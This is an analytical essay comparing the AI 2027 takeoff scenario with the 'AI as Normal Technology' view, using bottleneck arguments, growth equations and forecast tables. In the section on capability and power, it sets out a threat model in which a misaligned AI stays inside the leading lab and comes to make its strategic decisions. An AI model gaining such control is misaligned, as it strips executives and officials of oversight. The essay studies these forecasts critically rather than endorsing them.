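Benchmark scores can overstate how well an AI would do a job, because a test may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its users think it measures. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but largely leaves out job skills that are hard to test on a computer, like working out what a client wants. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is general, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work.

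Another of their cases is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Without knowing what keeps radiologists employed, forecasters can't be sure that it will last.

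The construct validity argument is also weaker for AI research than for law. Much of an AI researcher's work is running experiments on a computer and reading off numbers, so a test can resemble the job much more closely.

### What a self-improving lab would still lack

In his reply to the original essay, Scott Alexander was surprised that it barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own technical design. For example, even if Agent-4 designed a brilliant successor, the successor would still lack information about how a particular factory runs its night shift.

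*AI as Normal Technology* describes obstacles to building AI as well as deploying it, and the two kinds would affect a lab like OpenBrain very differently. Slow customers and cautious regulators hardly matter to a lab that uses its models for its own research. Its staff are enthusiastic, it can change its procedures quickly, and it doesn't need outside approval for each experiment. Only obstacles to building AI, such as missing data, experiments that take too long, or research problems that nobody knows how to solve, could stop the self-improvement loop in *AI 2027*.

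In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that they had found many more fundamental research challenges than they expected. They also suspected that AI researchers might be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. These judgments could go out of date much faster than a claim about how hospitals adopt AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI often has little room to outperform the best humans. It describes chess as unusual because the game rewards huge amounts of fast calculation. Many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information, and the paper argues that trained people are already close to that limit. Its two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

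Newman applies this to the choice of research directions. If choosing good experiments is like forecasting an election, a superhuman AI researcher couldn't do it much better than a talented human, and there wouldn't be the thousandfold room for improvement that Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose. But people have been wrong about where the limit is. According to the critique on Substack, humans had plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. The best humans in these fields were far from any irreducible limit, and nobody has shown whether AI research is more like these fields or like election forecasting.

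*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Substack essay, takes a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It argues that people overstate how far capable systems could get around the bottlenecks through internal deployment. The essay describes the bottlenecks as structural, so faster model development alone wouldn't remove them. That is probably true of drug trials, but the bottlenecks wouldn't necessarily hold back a lab whose main aim, for now, is a better AI researcher.

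Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). If they are wrong, they expect that their whole worldview will probably be wrong, because they see it and the worldview of *AI 2027* as coherent wholes that are hard to mix.

### How AI could slow science

Even a lab full of very productive AI researchers might make less progress than its output suggests. *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, discusses what they call the production-progress paradox. As Narayanan summarises it, individual researchers have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures.

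His explanation is that people can see output immediately but often recognise real progress only in retrospect. A university can count this year's papers but can't tell which will matter in 2045, so it rewards publishing more, and researchers do.

He thinks AI makes this worse because everyone uses the same few models, or similar ones, so their ideas gradually become alike. For example, a hundred research groups might each pursue a different question until they all start asking the same model what to work on. Suppose its suggestions lead them to the same ten questions, while its help triples the number of papers each group can write. Each group would be right to say that AI made it more productive, but the field would publish three times as much while exploring a tenth as many questions.

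Competition can waste the gains too. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, neither gets an advantage and the judge has twice as much to read. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar arms races in scientific research.

The paradox could affect OpenBrain especially strongly, since it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. If they all share the same blind spot, 300,000 copies may be no better at noticing it than one. But AI research gets quicker feedback than most science. A lab can often find out fairly soon whether a new training method produces a better model with the same computing power, and it loses money if it fools itself. It could also assign its copies to different ideas. Narayanan suspects it's too early to tell whether the problem will affect companies that rely on AI-led research.

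### Newman's ivory tower

*AI 2027* describes a lab that builds superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each round of progress has to wait for people to use the results of the previous one. Newman asks what would follow if labs can't develop AGI in isolation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a lab that keeps its best models to itself loses the outside use it needs to improve them.

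Newman also considers the opposite case, where some skills, such as coding, seem well suited to training inside a lab. An AI that became superhuman at coding might also pick up general skills, such as planning and tracking a long project, which would help it learn other work without much feedback.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a more detailed version with three phases. First, labs scale up their models until AI matches humans at AI research. Then AI research speeds up dramatically inside a data centre, while AI's skills in parts of the economy far from AI research may improve much more slowly. AI becomes expert in thousands of other fields only after that, by learning from data specific to each.

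In this version, much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about factories and hospitals is right, but it doesn't apply to AI research, because a lab is a real workplace for that job. Its researchers can watch the AI do research, correct it and train it on the corrections, without releasing anything. The ivory tower argument is therefore much stronger against a superintelligence that is good at everything than against automated AI research.

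Labs can also buy some of the outside world's knowledge. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, their spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computing power. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) suggests that a lab could pay enough people to let it record them at work, then use the recordings in its next training run. The recordings might capture much of the knowledge that people don't write down, but they wouldn't supply the results of drug trials that haven't been run.

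A reader of Newman's essay objected to the self-driving example. Teenagers can get a license after a few tens of hours of practice, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because the technology wasn't good enough. A future AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would still need practice on real roads, but much less. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale depends partly on AI continuing to need far more experience than people do.

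### A technology that could help people adopt it

People had to redesign factories around electric motors. Newman suggests that believers in short timelines would say AI is different from such earlier technologies, because a capable AI might adapt itself to a job instead of forcing people to restructure it. The critique on Substack goes further and rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI emulates it.

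The critique also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that general-purpose models don't remove the need for people to write the ordinary code around a product, which can run to a million lines for a social media recommender system. It says that a year after they wrote this, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written about 90% of its own code. Narayanan has answered similar evidence, Anthropic's data on automation, by saying that companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers.

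Narayanan and Kapoor say the parts of a workflow that AI takes over are unlikely to be the bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already made those parts more productive. The bottlenecks remain because of regulation or other outside constraints. They also think many of the limits on AI's power should be external, so an AI can't get past them by improving itself.

The two sides are partly talking about different obstacles. An AI agent could connect itself to a hospital's records, rewrite the forms and teach the night staff to use them, but it couldn't give itself a medical licence or accept legal liability for a death. AI could therefore speed up adoption a lot where firms lack know-how, but much less where they need permission. If electrifying factories took forty years mostly because firms had to learn how to use electricity, the precedent probably overstates the delay for firms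 that are free to reorganise.

Competition could also speed up AI's spread. Newman mentions start-ups, which have no old procedures to rebuild, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense, and that the law, customers and fear of liability will also restrain companies. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

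Newman reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's case to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety, even when capable AI makes it tempting to do otherwise. theahura thinks only the prediction matters, and sees no reason why AI couldn't do anything a human can, including managing other AIs. If that is right, supervising AI isn't a lasting source of human work. The critique on Substack, though, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

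### The position in 2026

On 9 July 2026, Narayanan gave a keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?* in Seoul at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research conferences. He addressed it to researchers worried that AI would take over their jobs. He said that software engineers and AI researchers were, perhaps ironically, having to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he used to write about.

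Narayanan argued that the normal technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take this possibility seriously, but he wasn't particularly worried about it. He thought no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expected jobs to change radically. He ended with a vision of humans and AI achieving "co-superintelligence."

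He also told his audience that if AI is about to replace researchers, they might as well make money quickly while their skills are still worth something. If AI instead amplifies what people can do, he said, this is the best time in history to build skills that complement it, and those who spend these years chasing money will miss that chance.

The essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, but in the keynote it was the main example of what could end the framework's usefulness. This exception makes the framework easier to defend but less applicable to *AI 2027*, which is a story about that discontinuity. Narayanan's separate claim that a breakthrough in a lab wouldn't quickly transform work outside it still counts against the story.

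In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They still expect the transformation of society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. They want to gather evidence on the pace of diffusion and its bottlenecks, and also on the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

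## The assumptions that separate the forecasts

### Where the two teams agree

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted the two-day workshop where no strong disagreement emerged about the next few years. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who attended with Larsen and Kapoor, later brought the two teams together and drafted the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025.

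Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because until then people can move to work that AI can't do. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's invoices, the bookkeeper can spend the day chasing late payers. Similarly, when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it would also be better than the bookkeeper at chasing late payers and at any other work the bookkeeper moved to.

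Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo's team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching the best people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs.

The workshop failed because the teams disagree about what happens once AI can do all of AI research, and they can agree about everything before that point without settling what follows. By November 2025, the *AI 2027* team's own medians for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep doing better on benchmarks and only doubt that the scores mean much.

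The two camps also agree on less than they seem to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the camps can't agree on how fast people are adopting AI now, and that each side grows more certain of its view as more data comes in. Two forecasters can predict the same number for next year and still draw opposite conclusions from it, so it helps if they agree in advance on what each result would mean.

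Both teams also say that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, even though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one. Secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. The teams want labs to tell the public about the latest trends in capability, the rules they try to give their models, and safety incidents. A lab could share all of this and still keep its best model to itself.

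In *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, Weinberg reduces the remaining dispute to two assumptions: that AI coders can speed up AI development enormously by improving themselves, and that advanced AI can control enough of the physical world to transform the economy quickly. Both are important, but five assumptions cover the dispute better, because these two leave out what the leading lab decides to do with its models and whether its rivals catch up.

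### Whether a lab can improve AI research without the outside world

The *AI 2027* team thinks a lab can teach a model research skills without needing customers, by using exercises that the lab makes itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking a model to replicate a paper, or to predict the result of an experiment before it runs. A lab could also ask a model whose training data ends six months ago to predict the most promising research breakthroughs since then.

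Kokotajlo and Lifland are not certain that this would work. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, and a 55% chance that it only lacks the right training exercises. In the remaining 30%, the gap is a scientific problem, for instance because nobody knows how to train a model on work that is so hard to grade. They guess that human researchers would need about five years to solve such a problem, so with the superhuman coder's fivefold speed-up, even this case would add only about a year.

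They also admit that the right answers to research exercises could be very hard to get, but argue that the lab would already have dealt with a similar problem. A superhuman coder would have learned to write programs that are secure, clean and faithful to what a scientist wanted, even though those qualities are hard to grade.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't think a lab could finish building it internally. A review in the law journal Jotwell explains their metaphor of a "ladder of generality", which society climbs through slow, messy work that buying more chips can't speed up. They allow that AI might improve its own methods. But in a passage Weinberg quotes, they point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment when self-improvement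 begins.

The takeoff in *AI 2027* requires only skill at AI research to start, so evidence that a model struggles in a law office or a warehouse doesn't settle whether the takeoff will happen.

### Whether compute or human judgment caps the speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make the coding in AI research about a hundred times faster, but estimate that algorithmic progress would go only about five times faster. They get there by multiplying several guesses:

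| Effect of superhuman coders | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| The lab can give most of its chips to its best project, because the next experiment is ready when the last one ends | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Agents catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Experiments can test more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of the same model share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 (a slowdown) |

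Their combined estimate is 5.8, and they settled on 5. Multiplying all the low ends gives about 1.9 and all the high ends 18, so modest changes to the guesses would produce a very different year.

Faster coding speeds up AI research only up to a point, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and the lab still needs chips to run them. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that the team's newer model gives a speed-up of perhaps fifteen times even with unlimited coding labour.

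If human judgment limits the pace of research, extra agents wait for a few people to make decisions. One reader of the joint statement asked what would happen if AI did 60–70% of research tasks while people still came up with all the creative ideas. Suppose AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the other 30% at their old speed. Research would go about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3) and stay at that speed until AI took over more of the remaining work.

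In *AI 2027*, this cap is still in place in June 2027. Agent-3 does most of the research, but Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that removing the humans would slow the research by 50%. Agent-4 removes the cap because it is better at AI research than any human. Compute then becomes the main limit, though under Lifland's definition of research taste, an AI with twice as much taste gets twice as much value from the same experiment compute.

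Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the sceptics' answer: researchers need experiments to learn which new algorithms work, so a shortage of chips also slows the search for better algorithms. On this view, AIs would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and use the result to get a little smarter again, in a takeoff lasting decades. If the lab can't get much more out of the chips it has, it must wait for the outside economy to supply more.

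Narayanan and Kapoor give people a larger role, expecting them to keep supervising AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, summarises a May 2025 debate in which Lifland replied to Kapoor that this role would last only for a short transition, until AIs became better at monitoring other AIs.

Anthropic describes a middle possibility. Its staff already find human code review a bottleneck, but Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This would give a lab a growing advantage without the explosion in *AI 2027*. Growth models of automated research formalize these bottlenecks.

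### Whether a lab gains more by withholding or by selling

A lab can use its chips to serve customers and earn money now, which it can spend on more chips, or to run experiments that help produce a better model later. OpenBrain increasingly prefers the experiments.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that labs are reluctantly accepting that success may come from building products and getting people to use them, rather than from racing to AGI and hoping it removes every obstacle. They consider GPT-5 a success by this standard because it switched between models automatically and got many more people to use the "thinking" ones. OpenAI also sends engineers to work with customers such as John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised pesticide advice.

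A lab might put engineers on products such as pesticide advice because it needs the money, though it would seem to have better uses for them if it expected to own the world's best research workforce next year. In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells products for most of the scenario, so labs' sales of good models today don't show that they would sell an automated researcher. It would be more informative to see whether labs wait longer to release models as the models get better at research.

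This evidence is hard to interpret because a lab may hold back a model that is too good at hacking, and to outsiders that looks the same as holding it back to use it for the lab's own research. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if the lab then sold a version that was just as good at research but couldn't hack.

### Whether a lead lasts

In *AI 2027*, faster research makes OpenBrain's lead more valuable, and the government might also widen that lead. In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Lifland said on AXRP that even if several companies had similar models, a company that became the government's favourite could probably crush the others.

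The scenario also includes reasons a lead might not last. Many of the secrets behind better algorithms are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and in May 2027 OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and live with people from other AI companies.

Diminishing returns are another problem for the leading lab. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a research field where ordinary human work would reach its limits in five to ten years. A lab working a hundred times as fast would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. It would then be stuck while its rivals caught up, unless it found a new approach or used its lead to gain some other advantage. If the limits are close, a very fast takeoff could therefore produce a short lead.

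Narayanan and Kapoor say much less about which lab is ahead. Their framework draws on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how the spread of technology shapes competition between countries. They think a country that invents more slowly but puts inventions to use faster may gain the advantage. dkalish finds Ding's work convincing but thinks the framework may fail to account for international competition and espionage. This gap would matter little if progress were gradual, but it could matter a great deal if someone stole an automated researcher.

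### Whether capability brings power before adoption

According to dkalish, the main disagreement is whether a more capable AI is automatically more powerful. In *AI 2027*, greater capability leads almost automatically to greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI's power depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and what they allow it to do.

The route to power that Lifland described on AXRP needs very few adopters, and businesses such as dental practices and insurance firms would not have to change how they work. A misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would do better to stay inside the leading company than to escape, because the company has the chips. Within months it might be making practically all the company's strategic decisions, because it was much better at them than the executives. Officials would see other people getting more done with it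 and feel pressure to use it themselves.

*AI 2027* also describes military and industrial routes. In its scenario, defence officials worry that a six-month lead might leave an enemy blind and defenceless in a cyberwar. Later, robot factories in special economic zones avoid the usual red tape. America builds about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month.

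Narayanan and Kapoor, who want external limits on AI's power, think people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of making it behave as people intend, and write that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the joint statement, both teams agree that today's AIs should not have autonomous control of tech companies or government decisions. The route to power that Lifland describes for AI requires people to hand over that control. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether executives and officials would follow that rule when breaking it looked very profitable, or when they feared that China would break it first.

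Weinberg doubts that a transformation could stay hidden. The Manhattan Project had to make only a few bombs, but remaking an army or an economy takes a huge number of physical objects, and people would notice the buildup and might try to stop it. Weinberg expects a political backlash against AI to slow the transformation and military competition to speed it up, and isn't sure which effect would be stronger. One reader answered that presidents and chief executives could do most of their work by email and video call, so an AI might gain enormous influence before anyone built a robot.

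A government that starts relying on AI is adopting it, and governments aren't known for adopting technology quickly. *AI 2027* assumes rapid adoption in a few important offices, which data on the average business wouldn't show.

### What each side should expect to see

For each of the five assumptions, the table describes what we should observe as AI takes over more of the research. It covers that period because both forecasts allow for several ordinary years first.

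| Question | If *AI 2027* is right | If *AI as Normal Technology* is right |
|---|---|---|
| Can a lab improve AI research without outside feedback? | Models get better at research before outsiders use them, including at choosing experiments | Gains are largest where a computer can mark the work; other skills improve mostly after people use the models in real jobs |
| What caps the research speed-up? | Progress accelerates as AI takes over judgment; chips are the main shortage, and better experiments stretch them | Agents produce much more code and many more results, but progress speeds up far less; people's judgment, missing data or slow experiments hold it back |
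| Does withholding pay better than selling? | The release lag grows for the best research agents; labs sell weaker versions and give research a larger share of their chips | Labs keep selling their best research agents soon after building them, and put more effort into products and customer support |
| Does a lead last? | The leader's advantage in ability grows, even if rivals stay the same number of months behind | Rivals and open-weight models keep catching up, and the difference in ability stays modest |
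| Does capability bring power before wide adoption? | A lab's AI starts making important company or government decisions while most businesses have changed little | Influence follows actual use, and laws, liability and human supervision continue to limit it |

Anyone can see when a model goes on sale, but only the lab knows how much faster its research is going. If *AI 2027* is right, the best evidence will be inside a company that has reasons to hide it. A lack of public evidence for a takeoff would therefore be stronger evidence against one if labs had to report their research speed-ups.

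A mixed result is also possible. AI might automate research completely while five labs stayed about equally advanced and sold everything they built. *AI 2027* would then have been right about self-improvement but wrong about labs keeping their best systems to themselves. This outcome involves no contradiction, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the two worldviews are hard to mix.

### Four combinations

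AI progress inside labs and its spread outside them can each be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. Fast progress means that AI makes research many times faster, and fast spread means that most organisations change how they work within a few years instead of a few decades.

| | Fast spread outside | Slow spread outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress inside labs** | *AI 2027*; a milder version is Anthropic's future of compounding gains | Anthropic's future of full recursive self-improvement, at least at first |
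| **Slow progress inside labs** | Anthropic's future in which progress stalls but today's AI spreads widely | *AI as Normal Technology* |

In one of the three futures Anthropic described in June 2026, the trend in capabilities stalls. Great research judgment might require a new idea, not just more compute and data, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic would still expect major changes as today's models spread, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. It considers a stall unlikely, because it hasn't yet seen any of its measures level off.

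In the future Anthropic thinks is most likely, AI does much of the work of developing AI, but humans still set the direction and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This forecast is closest to *AI 2027* in the table, though human judgment and other bottlenecks would keep the pace slower than Agent-4's.

Anthropic's third future is full recursive self-improvement, where the pace of progress depends on compute and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. People mostly oversee a growing "virtual lab". Some fields might benefit quickly, even if most people's lives changed slowly. Anthropic doesn't claim to know how the fast and slow changes would interact, so this future's place in the table is tentative.

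The forecasts also don't each fit in a single box. For much of 2027, OpenBrain's research advances rapidly while the public uses older models, so *AI 2027* starts in the top right before moving to the top left. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden takeoff, which puts them in the bottom right. But they say that the economy would change slowly even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so part of their thesis could hold in the top right. In the middle of 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, someone who looked only at hospitals and law firms might reasonably conclude that AI was a normal technology.

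The takeoff in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, so slow adoption in the wider economy doesn't refute it. Agent-3, an AI in the scenario, would keep writing code even if every clinic in America were slow to adopt AI.

Fast adoption of AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades, but it wouldn't show that a lab could get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, as *AI 2027* forecasts. Businesses could reorganise around AI within five years while labs still failed to automate research (the bottom-left combination).

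Adoption affects the takeoff indirectly, because revenue from customers helps pay for chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain earning $35 billion in revenue in 2026, and Dean projects four times as much for the leading company in 2027. If customers spent far less, OpenBrain might have to do its research with fewer chips.

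## Growth models of automated AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated OpenBrain's speed-ups by multiplying guesses about how a lab works. Economists study the same question with equations that describe how researchers in any field find new ideas. The equations show which facts about a lab determine whether automated research takes off, but not what those facts are, and labs have published only some of them.

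### What it takes to double the pace

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab uses four times as much compute every year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold each year. The two growth rates add when measured in doublings, so 2 doublings a year from compute and about 1.6 from algorithms make about 3.6.

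In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before. Cotra (2026) worked out what this would mean for Anthropic's researchers if AI caused the speedup, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the estimate.

AI agents don't make the supply of chips grow faster, at least at first, so all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling total progress requires four units a year, and compute still contributes only one, so algorithms have to contribute three, three times as many as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the total, algorithmic progress only has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5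 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and the extra progress may not all be due to AI.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the pace of algorithmic progress is the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays fixed, labour has to speed up by 4 to 9 times to speed up algorithmic progress by 2 to 3 times.

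Ideas also get harder to find, and a lab that works faster reaches the hard ones sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms improve at 2.5 times the old pace for six months. The lab makes fifteen months' worth of discoveries, so it reaches problems it would otherwise have met nine months later, with a larger staff. If staff numbers double every year, that staff would have been 68% larger. AI has to make up for the missing people, which raises the necessary uplift from about 6 (2.5 squared) to about 10.5. The lab also lacks nine months' growth in chips, which raises the necessary uplift further.

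Cotra's own estimate of labour uplift is "maybe" ten, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible. An uplift of ten means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, which gives her estimate some support, although people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

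### When automated research speeds itself up

A tenfold uplift that stayed at ten wouldn't keep progress at double speed for long, because the ideas would go on getting harder. Whether AI can outrun this depends on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With experiment compute fixed, a simplified version is:

g = c × Lᵖ ÷ Aᵇ

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A is its current level, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent p is below 1 if doubling research labour less than doubles g, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for chips. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the algorithms improve.

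As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as the lab can hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of L gives:

g = c × Aᵖ ÷ Aᵇ = c × Aᵖ⁻ᵇ

If p is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve. If p is smaller, each improvement still adds AI researchers, but their problems get harder faster than their numbers grow, so progress slows. Forecasters usually report the ratio r = p ÷ b, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. This ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles.

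Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the variable A in such models measures efficiency, so the number of AI researchers explodes, not their intelligence. The models are therefore something of a lower bound, since a lab could also make its AIs smarter.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extend earlier work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which argued that such an explosion was plausible. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Using their typical value for p, 0.3, the equation gives the following results, where ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient:

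| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | A doubling after ten others, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Takes 37% longer | Takes 23 times as long |
| 1.2 | Takes 3% less time | Takes 71% as long |
| 3.6 | Takes 14% less time | Takes 22% as long |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that research speeds up by a factor of 8 when a lab automates it, with a range from 2 to 32. They assume that software doubled every three months before automation, so at eight times the pace it would double every eleven days. At the median, research hardly accelerates after that initial jump. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is roughly as fast as the fastest fifth of their simulations.

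They also assume that r falls as software approaches the best that is physically possible, which they guess is between a million and ten thousand trillion times better than the first software to automate AI research. Even very fast progress would therefore end, though perhaps not before the AIs were far better than any human researcher.

### Where the numbers come from

Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 by adjusting a single measurement five times:

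| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The measurement comes from image recognition, and most of the adjustments to it are judgment calls. The second row doubles r based on toy experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, r would end up well below 1, and the forecast would change from mild acceleration to a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

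A more recent attempt, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. The paper assumes that 15% more research effort eventually yields 15% better algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It also estimates, from the relationship between compute and index scores, that 15% more effective compute adds about one point. The loop sustains itself if that point makes research at least 15% more productive, because that gain is enough to produce the next point.

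The best available estimate was that the speedup AI gives engineers grows by 9% with each point a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup. Assuming there was no speedup in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

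That 9% is probably too high as an average, because people overstate their own uplift and labour is only one part of research effort. It may still be too low for the present, since Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last six points, each would have added 26%, well above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

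Nobody outside the labs knows what share of a lab's research budget is spent on running AI researchers, or how much research speeds up when a lab replaces one model with the next. Labs could publish both figures. A lab could measure the speedup by giving some teams the new model and others the old one.

The AI Futures Model, the *AI 2027* team's current forecasting tool, uses a different method to forecast automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes its makers' preferred method, which extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026. He guessed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that a lab could do without its human engineers at an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21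 months. The starting value is uncertain because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4.

Three months later, the model's forecast proved badly wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4%. The team then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate and based its forecasts on them, without having settled what was wrong with the model. The team had thought those histories improbable in August, so it isn't clear how far to trust the new forecasts.

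### The time it takes to train a successor

The equation above treats every improvement as useful immediately, but a lab usually has to train a new model before better algorithms give it better researchers. Forethought's essay on explosion dynamics uses "generation time" for the length of one round of this loop, and proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example where the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the eleventh has to take less than nine hours. At some point the lab can't train and test a model any faster, and the explosion becomes ordinary, though still very rapid, growth.

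*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. A reproduction number of 1.5 means that a small gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation of AI. With two generations a year, gains multiply by 2.25 each year. More staff or chips raise that rate only if they shorten the generations or increase the reproduction number.

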